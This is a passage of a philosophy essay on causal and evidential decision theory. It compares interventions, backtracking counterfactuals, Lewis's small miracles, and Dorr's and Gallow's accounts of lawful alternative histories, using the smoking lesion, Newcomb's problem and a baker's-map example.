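Even an agent who knows all the causes has to decide which consistent worlds to use. Decision theorists often discuss this choice with an example based on a hypothesis that the statistician R. A. Fisher entertained in 1959. Suppose, contrary to fact, that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Half the population has the lesion. Smokers make up 80% of those with the lesion and 20% of those without it. Everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does. Smoking is worth 10 to each person and cancer −100.

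In equations, with L for the lesion, S for smoking and C for cancer:

- L = U_L
- S = |L − U_S|
- C = L
- Payoff = 10S − 100C

U_L is 1 for half the population. U_S is 1 for one person in five, independently of the lesion, and stands for whatever makes some people with the lesion abstain and some people without it smoke. It enters no other equation, and changing it always changes whether the person smokes, so both conditions of the proof hold. There are four kinds of people:

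| Lesion | U_S | Share of population | Smokes? | Payoff | Payoff if only U_S changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 40% | Yes | −90 | −100 |
| Yes | 1 | 10% | No | −100 | −90 |
| No | 0 | 40% | No | 0 | 10 |
| No | 1 | 10% | Yes | 10 | 0 |

A person is better off by 10 if she smokes, whether or not she has the lesion. An agent who does not know whether she has it can hold the lesion fixed in each case and change only U_S where necessary. If she smokes, her payoff is −90 or 10 with equal probability, which averages −40. If she abstains, it is −100 or 0 with equal probability, which averages −50. CDT gives the same values, so she should smoke.

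She could instead average over all the worlds in which she smokes, weighting each by its probability. Smokers with the lesion make up 40% of the population and smokers without it 10%, so 80% of smokers have the lesion, and smoking has a value of 0.8 × (−90) + 0.2 × 10 = −70. Only 20% of abstainers have the lesion, so abstaining has a value of −20. These are EDT's values, at least in its simplest form, and according to them she should abstain.

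The CDT and EDT calculations use the same worlds, all of which obey every equation. To evaluate smoking, each uses one world where the agent smokes and has the lesion and one where she smokes without it. CDT weights these worlds equally, whereas EDT weights them 80 to 20, so requiring consistency is not enough to single out CDT.

Preferring a world "close" to the actual one does not select it either, unless we specify what counts as close. Suppose we treat U_S as harder to change than the lesion, perhaps because it reflects a person's settled character, and change the lesion instead. Four in five people have U_S = 0 and smoke only if they have the lesion, and the rest smoke only if they don't. The value of smoking is then 0.8 × (−90) + 0.2 × 10 = −70, and the value of abstaining is −20. These values equal EDT's, but only because half the population has the lesion.

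The disagreement disappears if the agent knows whether she has the lesion. If she knows that she has it, both theories value smoking at −90 and abstaining at −100. LeRoy describes an everyday case with a similar structure, in which a family is deciding whether to send a student to an expensive private university. Family income affects both the choice and the student's later earnings. The family knows its own income, so it wants to know how the choice affects earnings at that level of income. Similarly, the smoker wants to know how smoking affects her outcome given her lesion status, but she doesn't know that status.

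### How the theory of backtracking weighs the possible changes

In *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, Julius von Kügelgen, Abdirisak Mohamed and Sander Beckers represent the choice among consistent worlds by weights P_B(u* | u), which give the probability that each alternative setting *u** of the background terms replaces the actual setting *u*. We start with the probabilities of all pairs of actual and alternative settings, and discard every pair that conflicts with the known facts about the actual world or with the supposition about the alternative one. We then add up the remaining probabilities for each alternative setting. Finally, we solve the original equations for each of these settings to find the probability of the outcome we are interested in.

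The weights can greatly affect the result. In the numerical model, infinitely many combinations of changes to U_X and U_Y would have made Y equal 3. Changing U_Y alone gives Z = 3, changing U_X alone gives Z = 4, and changing both equally gives Z = 3.5. With weights that fall off with distance from the actual values, the answer centres on 3.5 if the two terms are equally easy to change. It approaches 3, the result of the intervention, only as U_X becomes much harder to change than U_Y.

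Besides weights that depend on distance, the authors describe weights that ignore the actual world and give each setting its ordinary probability. They consider this an extreme view because it makes what actually happened irrelevant to what would have happened, but in the smoking case it yields exactly EDT's values. They also give a formula that mixes ordinary probability with distance. They do not say that one set of weights is correct for every purpose, and they see backtracking as a complement to interventions, suited to different questions.

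Giving no weight to changes in the lesion is not enough to recover CDT's values from this theory. Suppose fifty people have the lesion and fifty don't, and we draw a new value of U_S for each of them with the usual probabilities. In the new world, forty of the people with the lesion smoke, as do ten of those without it. Nobody's lesion status has changed, but if we select the people who smoke in the new world, 80% of them have the lesion, and the value of smoking is again −70. This happens because discarding the pairs that conflict with the supposition also tells us something about the actual world.

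The point generalises, although the paper does not apply its theory to decisions. The authors think it natural for the weights to treat the actual and alternative worlds symmetrically, which they equate with giving the background terms the same overall probabilities in both. If the weights have this property and the agent has no evidence about her own case, then the probability of cancer on the supposition that she smokes must equal the ordinary conditional probability of cancer given smoking, whatever measure of distance we use. To get −40, we have to work out separately what would happen to each person if she smoked, then average the results using the probabilities we had before supposing anything. CDT therefore requires us to choose how to average as well as what to hold fixed.

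*Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* points out another problem with letting every background term vary. The calculation may then change things that have nothing to do with bringing about the supposed event, as in the example of the driver's left turn in heavy traffic.

### Closest states

Lewis's theory of counterfactuals has no background terms, but it leaves a similar choice open. On that theory, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the closest states in which its antecedent holds. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass distinguish two degrees to which a ranking of states by closeness can match a causal model. A ranking "corresponds" to a model if, when we suppose values for all the variables except one, the remaining variable has the value given by its equation in all the closest states where the supposition holds. A ranking "strongly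 corresponds" if, in addition, every combination of values is available as a state, including those that break equations, and the background terms keep their actual values unless the supposition itself rules them out.

Strong correspondence excludes backtracking by admitting states that break equations, such as the morning when the driver turns left even though the habit of turning right is undisturbed. Ordinary correspondence leaves open whether the closest state has different background terms.

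Halpern and Pass illustrate this with Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. A single background variable determines who throws. Suppose the closest state in which Billy does not throw is one in which nobody throws. The bottle then survives, so Billy's throw counts as a cause of its shattering, even though his rock arrived too late. In another consistent state, Suzy throws alone and the bottle shatters, as it does when we intervene to stop Billy from throwing. The background variable enters the equations for both throws, so the proof's first condition fails. This second state still agrees with the intervention because the variable's new value happens to leave Suzy's throw unchanged. Both states obey the equations, and only the closeness ranking determines which one is used to evaluate the counterfactual.

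### Agents as settings of the background terms

In Sjölander's framework, an agent is one complete setting of the background terms, and a population is a probability distribution over settings. EDT averages the payoff over the agents whose settings lead them to perform an act, while CDT intervenes to make every agent perform the act and averages over all of them.

Sjölander notes that these are both averages over a population, and proposes that an agent should instead choose the act with the highest payoff for her, which the paper calls personal decision theory. This can give different advice from CDT when an act affects people differently. Suppose that smoking is good for 60% of people and bad for the rest, and score a good result as 1 and a bad one as 0. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes and the average score is 0.6, but if everyone knows her own case and follows personal decision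 theory, the average is 1. In the lesion example above, everyone gains from smoking, so the two theories agree.

Sjölander sees little point in distinguishing causal from evidential value for a single agent, because an act has the same payoff whether the agent chooses it or an intervention imposes it. This is true of the act the agent actually performs. But her setting does not lead to the other act, and by Sjölander's own definition, an agent whose setting does lead to it is a different agent. The agreement result helps close this gap, because if the two agents differ only in a background term that affects nothing but the decision, the second gets exactly the payoff that an intervention would have given the first.

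Sjölander also compares decision theories by imagining a policymaker who can cause the whole population to follow one theory, for example through education, and who wants the highest average payoff. Suppose that agents have correct beliefs about whatever their theory requires them to consider, and that following a theory affects their payoff only through the act they choose. Then CDT does at least as well as any theory that makes the same recommendation to everyone, and personal decision theory does at least as well as any theory. In the lesion example, a population that follows CDT smokes and averages −40, while one that follows EDT abstains and averages −50. Each member of the EDT population expected −20 because that expectation was based on a mixed population, in which people who abstained were less likely to have the lesion.

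This comparison favours CDT, but it relies on an intervention on the theory that people follow. Someone who doubts that interventions are the right way to evaluate acts may have the same doubt about theories. The policymaker's intervention is easier to defend than the driver's, because education is a real process that can change how people decide. In Sjölander's model of the smoking case, the theory an agent follows also has its own background term. If that term could have made everyone follow CDT, the proof applies, and the population's average of −40 is the average in a world where every equation holds. But a smoker is choosing only for herself, and a defender of EDT can argue that her choice is evidence about her lesion in a way that a policymaker's decree is not.

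### Why hold the lesion fixed?

Several authors let the choice of worlds depend on the question. According to *Transporting the Past* (2026), it depends on whether the question is about an external manipulation or an alternative history under unchanged mechanisms. *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (2026) recommends backtracking for questions about how individuals respond to changed circumstances. People also seem to switch depending on the question. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* cites experiments in which participants were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of an imagined event, while most did not backtrack when asked directly about its effects. A deliberating person fits neither of the cases in *Transporting the Past* neatly, because nobody is manipulating her from outside and she is not trying to reconstruct a different history.

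Stern gives a practical reason for attending to effects. The American football coach Pete Carroll lost a championship game after calling a pass that the other team intercepted, and he might wonder what would have happened had he called a run. Asking what would have had to happen earlier in the game for him to call a run would not help him coach better. If he holds the circumstances fixed and asks only about the effects of calling a run, he can use what he learns the next time he faces similar ones.

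The smoker can reason the same way up to a point. If she holds her lesion status fixed, she finds that smoking is better by 10 whether or not she has the lesion. But unlike Carroll, who knows the circumstances of his call, she does not know whether she has the lesion, and according to EDT her choice is evidence about that. Stern answers on behalf of causal decision theorists that her genes are beyond her control, so their correlation with her choice should not affect what she does. This reason for holding the lesion fixed does not depend on whether the resulting world is consistent.

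## Could the intervention be justified without a consistent alternative?

The smoker cannot control whether she has the lesion, which gives her a reason to hold it fixed whether or not the world she then imagines is consistent. A causal decision theorist might extend this reason to every intervention and do without consistent alternatives, but would still have to explain what kind of world the driver imagines when she imagines turning left. Some philosophers hold that a genuine choice is itself an intervention, so a left turn would contradict nothing. David Lewis let the imagined world break a law of nature. Gallow argues in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* that neither the laws nor the initial state of the universe would have been different if the driver had turned left.

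### Is a choice an intervention?

Meek and Glymour (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argue that much of the debate between CDT and EDT is misplaced. On their proposal, both sides can value an option as EDT does, by what the agent should expect given that it occurs, but they disagree about what occurs. The driver could condition on the event of turning left, or on an action of hers that brings that event about. If the action is an intervention, nothing else in the model causes it, so it tells her nothing about her habits. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, gives a rule of this form:

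V(decide(a)) = Σₛ P(s | decide(a)) · u(a, s)

This is EDT's formula with a decision in place of an act. It is meant to give CDT's advice to agents who believe their acts are not caused by circumstances beyond their control. But an agent who thinks her genes helped produce her decision should treat the decision as evidence about her genes, and the formula then gives EDT's advice.

The condition looks false in Newcomb's problem. The predictor is nearly always right, so the agent has little reason to think that her choice is independent of the prediction. According to Stern, those who would take both boxes can reply that a choice is genuine only if it is an intervention, and that the standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. The agent should then ignore the possibilities in which she is not intervening, even if she thinks they are by far the most likely. By the same reasoning,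 the driver would ignore the mornings on which her habit determines the turn.

This defence still relies on consistent alternatives. An intervention in this sense is the kind of background term that the proof of exact agreement required. If every choice is such an intervention, Leong's second premise is true of every option. But Leong's view requires less, since it can also use a left-turning habit, which is not an intervention.

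Schwarz (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, objects that some agents have no interventions available. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might make occasional mistakes because it has imperfect evidence about the agent's disposition, even though that disposition fully determines her choice. The choice then has no background term, and nothing could set it independently of the disposition. Schwarz thinks that this agent still faces a decision, as a robot does, and that decision theory should not presuppose a kind of freedom that almost nobody attributes to robots. If she is sure that her disposition settles what she does, she also cannot ignore the possibilities in which she is not intervening, because those are the only possibilities left.

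A background term may also be the wrong kind of thing to condition on. Suppose random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes override her disposition. They satisfy the technical definition of an intervention, but she does not control them, and they need not respond to her beliefs or desires. If she calculates the value of taking one box by conditioning on such a fluctuation, she is evaluating an involuntary twitch. This objection has less force against Leong's view, which does not identify the agent's option with the twitch. It requires only that the world with the twitch be possible and that the payoff there be the one she calculated.

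### Independent in the world, dependent in belief

Even if every choice is an intervention, EDT's formula may not give CDT's advice. Meek and Glymour rely on the causal Markov condition, a standard assumption of causal modelling. It implies that two variables are probabilistically independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or we have taken into account a common effect of both. Stern accepts the condition for objective chances but denies that it applies to a person's degrees of belief.

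His example concerns rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai on the same day, which you are certain have no causal connection. One meteorologist gives each a chance of 0.8, another gives each a chance of 0.4, and both treat the two as independent. You know that one of them is right but have no idea which, so your probability for bad air is 0.6. Then you see rain in New Orleans. This is evidence for the first meteorologist, whose probability of being right rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so your probability for bad air in Shanghai should rise to about 0.67.

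Schwarz shows how the same thing can happen with choices. Suppose an agent's intervention settles whether she smokes, and she is certain that it has no effect on cancer. She divides her confidence equally between two hypotheses. According to one, the chance that she intervenes to smoke and the chance that she gets cancer are both 0.9, and according to the other, both are 0.1. Her probability of cancer is 0.5 before she chooses. But intervening to smoke supports the hypothesis with the higher chances, so conditional on it, the probability of cancer is

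0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

and conditional on intervening to abstain it is 0.18. If we add the payoffs from the lesion example, 10 for smoking and −100 for cancer, smoking has a value of −72 and abstaining −18. The formula tells her to abstain because of a correlation that she knows is not causal, which is what CDT was supposed to prevent.

In earlier work, Stern avoided this by evaluating the options separately under each causal hypothesis *K* and averaging the results with the agent's present confidence in each:

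U(a) = Σ_K P(K) · Σₛ P(s | do(a), K) · u(a, s)

Smoking then has a value of −40 and abstaining −50, as they did under CDT in the lesion example. But adopting this rule means giving up the idea that both sides could share EDT's formula. *The Chances of Choices* tries to keep the formula by restricting what counts as a genuine choice. In one version, the agent must be certain of the chance that she will take each option. All the hypotheses she considers then agree about those chances, so her choice cannot be evidence for one hypothesis over another. A stricter version requires all the options to have equal chances.

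The stricter version is meant to deal with agents who have news from the future. Hitchcock (2016) had already extended Meek and Glymour's approach to such "exotic" situations, involving crystal balls or time travellers. In Stern's example, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Either smoking or a genetic condition could cause this, and the baby's prospects are better if the cause is smoking. Intervening to smoke would explain the low weight and so make the genetic condition less likely, although smoking cannot change the baby's genes. The weaker restriction does not help, because she may know the exact chance of each option. But the oracle's news makes one option more likely than the other, so under the stricter restriction her choice is not genuine.

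Requiring equal chances is a strong restriction. It implies that the driver is not making a genuine choice at the junction if her habit gives a right turn a 90% chance. Stern argues that the restriction would solve the problems with Meek and Glymour's proposal, but he leaves open whether we should accept it.

Schwarz draws a different conclusion from Stern's earlier formula. He argues that once we average over causal hypotheses, we no longer need interventions. In Newcomb's problem, one hypothesis says that the opaque box is full and the other that it is empty. Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 under each hypothesis, even if we condition on the act in the ordinary way. The resulting theory is roughly the version of CDT that Lewis and Skyrms proposed.

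However, averaging over hypotheses works only if they omit enough detail. Suppose a hypothesis specifies that the driver has a right-turning habit and that nothing disturbs it. This rules out a left turn, so the probability of any journey time given the hypothesis and a left turn is undefined. She has to use a coarser hypothesis, such as one about the roads and the traffic. Leong can justify this in her case because the coarser hypothesis is true in consistent worlds where she turns left and in others where she turns right, and the facts it omits affect the journey only through the turn. Without such a justification, averaging over hypotheses hides the conflict between the act and its causes, much as leaving the habit out of the model did.

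### Lewis's small miracle

Lewis allowed the conflict and resolved it by changing the laws. He evaluates a counterfactual in the closest worlds where its antecedent holds, so he needs an account of what makes a world close. Critics used an example about President Nixon to object to the idea that closeness is similarity. If Nixon had pressed a certain button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses it and the signal fails seems much more similar to ours than a world in ruins.

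Lewis replied in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979) that ordinary impressions of similarity are the wrong guide. He ranked worlds by the following priorities, with the most important first:

1. Avoid large and widespread violations of our laws.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches ours exactly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate match.

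Assuming determinism, we can compare four worlds in which Nixon presses the button.

| What happens | Violations of our laws | Exact match with our world |
|---|---|---|
| A few extra neurons fire in his brain, he presses the button, and war follows | One small | Until shortly before he presses it |
| He presses it and no law ever fails | None | At no time |
| The extra neurons fire, but then the signal dies in the wire | Two small | Until shortly before he presses it |
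| The extra neurons fire, but then every trace of what he did disappears | Large and widespread | At all times except a brief interval |

On Lewis's account, the world with the extra neurons and the war is the closest. The law-abiding world has no exact match with ours, and exact match matters more than avoiding one small violation. If a second violation stops the signal, the future is roughly like ours, but rough likeness counts for little. The future still doesn't match ours exactly, because Nixon's memories and his fingerprint on the button remain. Removing every such trace would take a large violation.

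In the closest world where the driver turns left, a small miracle in her brain makes her do so. Her habit and the traffic are unchanged, and she arrives after twenty-five minutes. This is a complete world with its own history, unlike the solution to a set of altered equations, but Leong can't use it in the argument because it breaks a law.

In *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981), Lewis argued that someone may be able to perform an ordinary act that would require a law to have failed, even though nobody is able to *break* a law. To break a law, she would have to perform an act that itself violated a law or caused a violation, such as driving faster than light. If the driver turned left, a miracle would have occurred just before the turn, but her turn would be neither the miracle nor its cause.

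This preserves the claim that she could have turned left, but she still cannot hold fixed everything her act does not cause, because the laws are different in the world Lewis proposes.

### When should the miracle happen?

A later miracle preserves more of the past, but a miracle can come too late. In *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, Dorr (2016) imagines that he was in his kitchen from eleven until one and asks what would have happened if he had begun driving to Princeton at noon. If everything before noon had been exactly the same, he would have been in the kitchen until noon and then instantly in his car, and he might well have crashed from the surprise. Further miracles could remove the surprise and fill the vacuum in the kitchen. But if somebody was filming there, another miracle would have to alter the recording made at 11:59 to show an empty kitchen, to keep the story coherent. What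 the recording shows would then depend on whether he set off at noon, although neither causes the other.

Lewis therefore let the miracle happen a little earlier, with a short transition before the supposed event. Dorr has time to walk to his car, and the driver has time to change lanes instead of swerving across the traffic. But then the recent past also differs. If the driver had turned left, she would have been in the other lane fifteen seconds earlier.

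Lewis hoped that this would not amount to saying that later events cause earlier ones. He thought the transition could happen in many ways, so there might be no detailed truth about how the recent past would have been different. Dorr doubts that this always works. Suppose a bomb explodes and the flimsy building around it collapses. A tiny miracle just beforehand could prevent both events. For the bomb to explode without the collapse, someone would have had to move the bomb or shore up the building, which requires an earlier miracle. Since Lewis prefers the latest small miracle, his theory implies that if the building had not collapsed, the bomb would not have exploded, which makes an earlier event depend on a later one in a definite way.

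So even on Lewis's account, the driver lets part of the past vary. This is harmless if nothing she cares about depends on which lane she was in. But to show that, she has to check whether the transition affects the payoff, just as a defender of consistent alternatives has to check whether the causes of the changed decision affect it.

### Frank's glass of water

Dorr's main complaint concerns the laws. He traces the conflict between the past, the laws and a different act to three principles: if someone had acted differently, some complete stretch of early history would have been the same; the laws would still have been true; and whatever follows from things that would have been true would also have been true. Lewis gives up the principle about the laws, while Dorr gives up the one about history.

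Dorr illustrates an unwelcome consequence of Lewis's choice with Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a simple deterministic law, *L*, which is true. Frank is debating Nancy, who believes that *L* has isolated exceptions. Nobody has put a glass of water on his lectern. If somebody had, then according to Lewis a small miracle would have occurred, so *L* would have had an exception. Frank would then have devoted his career to a mistake, and Nancy would have been right.

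A defender of Lewis could reply that talk of Frank's career makes us hold the laws fixed when we usually would not. Dorr answers that the claim about the glass sounds at least as false when the speakers have no idea what Frank worked on. Nor does he think there is an equally good argument for holding the past fixed. That argument would need someone who had devoted her career to a truth about the early universe that, together with the laws, entails that there is no glass on her lectern. No human being could formulate such a truth in physical terms, because it would specify an enormous number of quantities to an absurd number of decimal places. Dorr imagines a scholar called Lavinia who avoids this problem by defending the claim that the first million years of history, together with *L*, entail that this lectern has no glass on it today. If someone had brought her water, her career would have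 been devoted to a mistake. But this is much less strange, because the claim she spent her career defending was about that lectern.

The consequences extend to emotions and decisions. Dorr suggests that it is irrational to regret an act, all things considered, if you believe things would have been worse without it. If Frank accepts Lewis's view and cares most about his career, he can get rid of any regret by reflecting that his life's work would have been mistaken if he had acted otherwise.

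Suppose also that Frank buys ten lottery tickets every time he leaves the house, and wonders whether to buy them today. He values a career spent on the truth at 1,000, and buying the tickets wastes 10. Let *p* be his probability that he will buy them. If he is going to buy them, *L* would have failed had he refrained, and if he is going to refrain, *L* would have failed had he bought them. Under CDT, buying has a value of 1,000*p* − 10 and refraining has a value of 1,000(1 − *p*). So under CDT he should buy the tickets whenever *p* exceeds 0.505, and he has good reason to think it does, because he has bought them every time before.

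Nancy is worse off. Frank convinces her that *L* is true, and she now wishes it were false, so that her career would not have been a mistake. For her, every option she does not take would have brought the welcome miracle. If nothing else is at stake, the best option is always the one she thinks she is less likely to choose, so as soon as she notices herself leaning one way, she has a reason to go the other.

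Dorr responds to these cases by keeping CDT and revising the counterfactuals, whereas Arif Ahmed uses bets with a related structure to argue for EDT. Dorr's revision faces an objection. Philosophers often say that counterfactual dependence is enough for causation. If the distant past would have been different had the driver turned left, this principle would imply that her turn affects the distant past. Dorr rejects the principle, and the exploding bomb gives Lewis a reason to reject it too.

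A harder case is a universe that began perfectly symmetrical and whose laws preserve the symmetry. If we hold both simple facts fixed, your mirror image on the far side of the universe would have raised an arm if you had raised yours, although neither of you affects the other. Boris Kment took this to show that we should not trust the intuitions about Frank. Dorr accepts the strange result, arguing that we should extrapolate from familiar cases to exotic ones.

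Frank's case is a stronger objection to the small miracle than to the intervention. A structural causal model of the debate would have variables for the glass and for the subject of Frank's research, but probably none for whether *L* is true. Intervening on the glass would leave his career unchanged. The problem arises when someone takes the intervention to describe a complete world in which *L* fails.

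### Could both the laws and the past have been the same?

Gallow thinks that Lewis and Dorr each reject a true claim. Lewis denies that there would have been no miracle if the driver had turned left, and Dorr denies that the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same if she had turned left. The two claims they reject lead to a contradiction only if we can combine them and infer whatever they jointly entail, which Gallow's theory does not allow in general.

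On this theory, a counterfactual about an event's effects is true if a correct causal model makes it true when we set the relevant variable and solve the equations. A model with one equation is correct if it meets three conditions:

- The variables do not overlap, and every combination of their values is possible.
- The equation still holds in every world not too different from ours in which we vary the causes it mentions.
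- None of those causes influences another.

For example, suppose you decline a bet on heads and the coin lands heads. Your winnings are W = B · H, where B is 1 if you bet and 0 if you do not, and H is 1 for heads and −1 for tails. Betting does not influence the coin, so we set B to 1, leave H at 1, and conclude that you would have won.

In a model that contains only the driver's turn and whether a miracle occurs, we can change the turn and leave the other variable alone, provided the turn does not influence miracles. It follows that there would have been no miracle if she had turned differently. Similarly, a model with only her turn and the initial conditions implies that the initial conditions would have been the same. But no correct model contains all three variables, because the actual initial conditions and the absence of a miracle necessitate a right turn and so cannot be combined with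 a different one. The theory therefore does not determine whether the initial conditions would have been the same and there would also have been no miracle.

Someone who follows Lewis will object that the turn does influence miracles, since the nearest worlds where the driver turns left contain a miracle and our world, where she turns right, does not. Gallow answers that we must also consider slightly different ways of turning right. He compares this to the birth of Jesus, which did not by itself determine that the Defenestration of Prague would occur in 1618. Jesus could easily have been born in a slightly different way, and small differences could have grown until nothing like the Defenestration happened. Likewise, if we produce the other right turns by small miracles, then some right-turn worlds contain a miracle and some do not, so the direction of her turn does not determine whether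 there is a miracle. If we follow Dorr instead, none of the nearby worlds contains a miracle, whichever way she turns. Gallow argues in the same way that her turn does not influence the initial conditions.

In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Schwarz raises eleven objections, several of which Gallow answered in the discussion below the post. One concerns the worlds that are "not too different" from ours. By any intuitive standard, our world is more similar to itself than a world with a miracle is. So the theory must rely on some other standard, and Schwarz sees little independent reason to adopt it.

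Another objection brings back the problem of the late miracle. A dam bursts and sweeps several cars off the valley road. If there had been no cars on the road when the dam burst, nobody would have died, and nobody would have opened an inquiry into vanishing cars. But suppose a model has variables for whether cars entered the road earlier, whether they are on it when the dam bursts, and whether there is an inquiry. If we intervene to remove the cars but leave their earlier entry in place, the model predicts an inquiry. Gallow replied that variables carry presuppositions, and that when we talk about cars entering the road, we normally assume they will be on it afterwards. Schwarz did not see how this helps, since whether the cars entered is what should vary when we imagine the road empty.

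In his last objection, the driver is confident that there are no miracles and that the initial conditions are *C*. On Gallow's view, she should accept a bet that pays if there are no miracles, and also a bet that pays if the initial conditions are *C*. But if someone offers both as a single bet, the theory has no model of it and does not determine what she should do. Gallow replied with an analogy to an unflipped coin. It can be reasonable to flip it for a bet that it will not land heads, or for a bet that it will not land tails, but not for a bet that it will do neither. The analogy does not quite fit, because a bet on neither pays only if both conditions hold, whereas Schwarz's combined bet pays something for each. Two bets on the coin, one against heads and one against tails, would together pay exactly once whichever way it landed.

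The difficulty is more serious if CDT weights complete states, as in the formula P(s | do(a)). Suppose that under do(T = 0) there is no miracle with probability 1, and the initial conditions are *C* with probability 1. By the ordinary rules of probability, both hold together with probability 1, but no possible state has both together with a left turn. An agent can follow Gallow in declining to combine the counterfactuals, but she cannot avoid combining the probabilities. She could use one set of states for bets about the laws and another for bets about the past, but she would need a reason for choosing one set over the other each time. For everyday decisions she can avoid the problem by leaving both variables out, as the driver does when she thinks only about roads and traffic.

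Schwarz makes a similar point about the models that Gallow hopes someone will eventually develop, which could include overlapping variables. If such a model included the driver's turn, miracles and the initial conditions, setting the turn to the left would have to change the initial conditions, produce a miracle or yield an impossible combination. Gallow wanted to avoid all three results.

### What each justification gives up

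Leong's view uses a complete world that obeys the actual laws, and it can be used to advise an agent whose decision has sufficient causes. But it allows that world's past to differ from the actual past, and it treats the intervention as an approximation that may fail.

| Rival justification | What it gives up that Leong's view keeps | What it keeps that Leong's view gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A choice is an intervention | Advice for agents who are certain that earlier causes settle their choices | The claim that intervening is the correct way to evaluate a choice |
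| A small miracle | The truth of the actual laws in the imagined world | An exact match with the past until shortly before the act |
| Gallow's semantics | A single complete world from which to work out all the consequences | The judgment that the initial conditions would have been the same |

All four views allow the driver to conclude that a left turn would take twenty-five minutes, provided that nothing else they change affects the roads or the traffic. The differences between the views matter more in Newcomb's problem, where a small miracle just before the choice doesn't change the prediction, but a different disposition in the agent may change it.

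Lewis's view also has the advantage that, for almost any ordinary act, there is a world where a small miracle brings it about after a past exactly like ours. A world where the act happens without breaking the laws must differ from ours all the way back, and Lewis doubted that it could stay even approximately like ours for long. Dorr thinks it can, with only microscopic differences until shortly before the act. If Lewis is right, a left turn that obeys the laws might require a different town or driver, and Leong's second premise would fail even for an ordinary drive to work.

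## Can a law-abiding world match ours until just before the decision?

Under determinism, a law-abiding world in which the driver turns left can match ours only approximately. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, saw no guarantee that the differences would become negligible further back in time. He also found it hard to imagine two deterministic worlds like ours staying only slightly different, because small differences have so many chances to cause bigger ones.

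Lewis's story about Nixon illustrates how small differences grow. In the world where the signal dies in the wire, Nixon's memoirs are a little more sanctimonious. Millions of people read them, the change affects the character of a few hundred, and a few of those make different choices at crucial moments. If the differences between the driver's world and a law-abiding left-turn world had been growing like this since the beginning of the universe, the second world might contain no driver and no junction. Lewis added that counterfactuals would then be useless, because we know far too little to work out what such a world would contain.

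### Three principles and a contradiction

Dorr answers Lewis while arguing about which of the three principles behind the conflict to give up. He calls them Past (about history), Laws (about the laws), and Closure (about what follows from things that would have been true). If all three hold and determinism is true, then had the driver turned left, everything would have been exactly as it is, including her right turn. Dorr calls this Triviality.

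Someone might accept Triviality on the grounds that we all tacitly assume determinism is false when we think about people. Dorr replies that the same problem would arise for dominoes. Given a description of some dominoes in a deterministic world, we can work out what would happen if they were arranged differently, and he finds it implausible that all such reasoning is mistaken.

Closure seems to fail for impossible suppositions. Everything follows from an impossibility, and it is arguably impossible for Dorr to be a poached egg, so Closure would imply that if he had been a poached egg, he would have been a normal human being. Closure may also fail for infinite sets of premises. But the argument about the driver needs only a possible supposition and two premises, one about history and one that combines the laws. Anyone who rejects Closure here, as Gallow does, has to reject it in the kind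 of case where it seems most plausible.

The remaining choice is between Laws and Past. Dorr gives up Past, which seems like a problem because we constantly rely on history when we imagine things going differently. For example, if John had forgotten breakfast this morning, it would have been the first time in months, and if the driver had turned left, it would have been the first time in ten years. Dorr agrees that a good theory should make most such judgments true. But they require only that the imagined past match ours in breakfasts and turns, not in the exact position of every particle.

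In *On the Plurality of Counterfactuals*, Holguín and Teitel (2024) state a substitute for Past that someone in Dorr's position could accept: all the truths about macroscopic matters, such as tables, chairs and countries, would have been the same up to the relevant time. Leong's second premise is similar, because it allows the past to differ so long as nothing else that matters does.

### How close can a different history stay?

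To show that lawful worlds can stay close to ours, Dorr uses the fact that our best deterministic theories have continuous dynamics. Write *F(x, p)* for the state that the laws produce *x* seconds after state *p*, and *d(p, q)* for how dissimilar two states are. Continuity means that we can keep the change in *F(x, p)* as small as we like by making the changes in *x* and *p* small enough. If *d* is also continuous, then for any initial state *p*, any finite time *t* and any tolerance ε greater than zero, every state *p′* close enough to *p* satisfies

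d(F(x, p′), F(x, p)) < ε for every x from 0 to t

So a world that starts close enough to ours stays within the tolerance for the whole period. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the claim is false for some tolerance ε. We can then choose initial states p₁, p₂, … that get closer and closer to *p*, and times x₁, x₂, … between 0 and *t* at which the resulting histories are at least ε away from ours.
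2. Since all these times lie in a finite interval, infinitely many of them converge on a single time *y*.
3. Along that subsequence, both F(xₖ, pₖ) and F(xₖ, p) approach F(y, p), because *F* is continuous.
4. The distance between them therefore approaches zero, but we assumed that it was always at least ε.

The result covers only a finite stretch of time, so Dorr assumes that the past is finite. He can accept that differences grow. If they double every second, a world must start within about ε/2ᵗ of ours to stay within ε of it for *t* seconds. That distance is tiny but greater than zero, and some states lie within it.

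### A decision in a string of digits

We can calculate an example with the baker's map, a simple chaotic system that Ebtekar (2021), in *Information dynamics and the arrow of time*, uses as a stand-in for classical mechanics. Its states are the points (x, y) of a square whose sides have length 1. At each step, the map stretches the square to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle and stacks the right half on the left:

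(x, y) → (2x − b, (y + b)/2), where b is 1 if x is at least ½ and 0 otherwise

The map is simpler to describe in binary. We write the digits of x from left to right and the digits of y from right to left, to their left, which gives one string that is infinite in both directions. Each step shifts the whole string by one place, so the leading digit of x becomes the leading digit of y. One state fixes all earlier and later states.

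Let the leading digit of x at step 49 represent the driver's decision, with 1 for a right turn and 0 for a left turn. At step 0, this is digit 50 of x. Suppose it is 1. To get a history with a left turn, we change that digit to 0 at the start and leave every other digit alone. Both histories obey the rule at every step, so we have changed the decision without a miracle.

| Step | Place of the changed digit in x | Gap between the two histories | Visible in the first ten digits? |
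|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 60 | about 10⁻¹⁸ | No |
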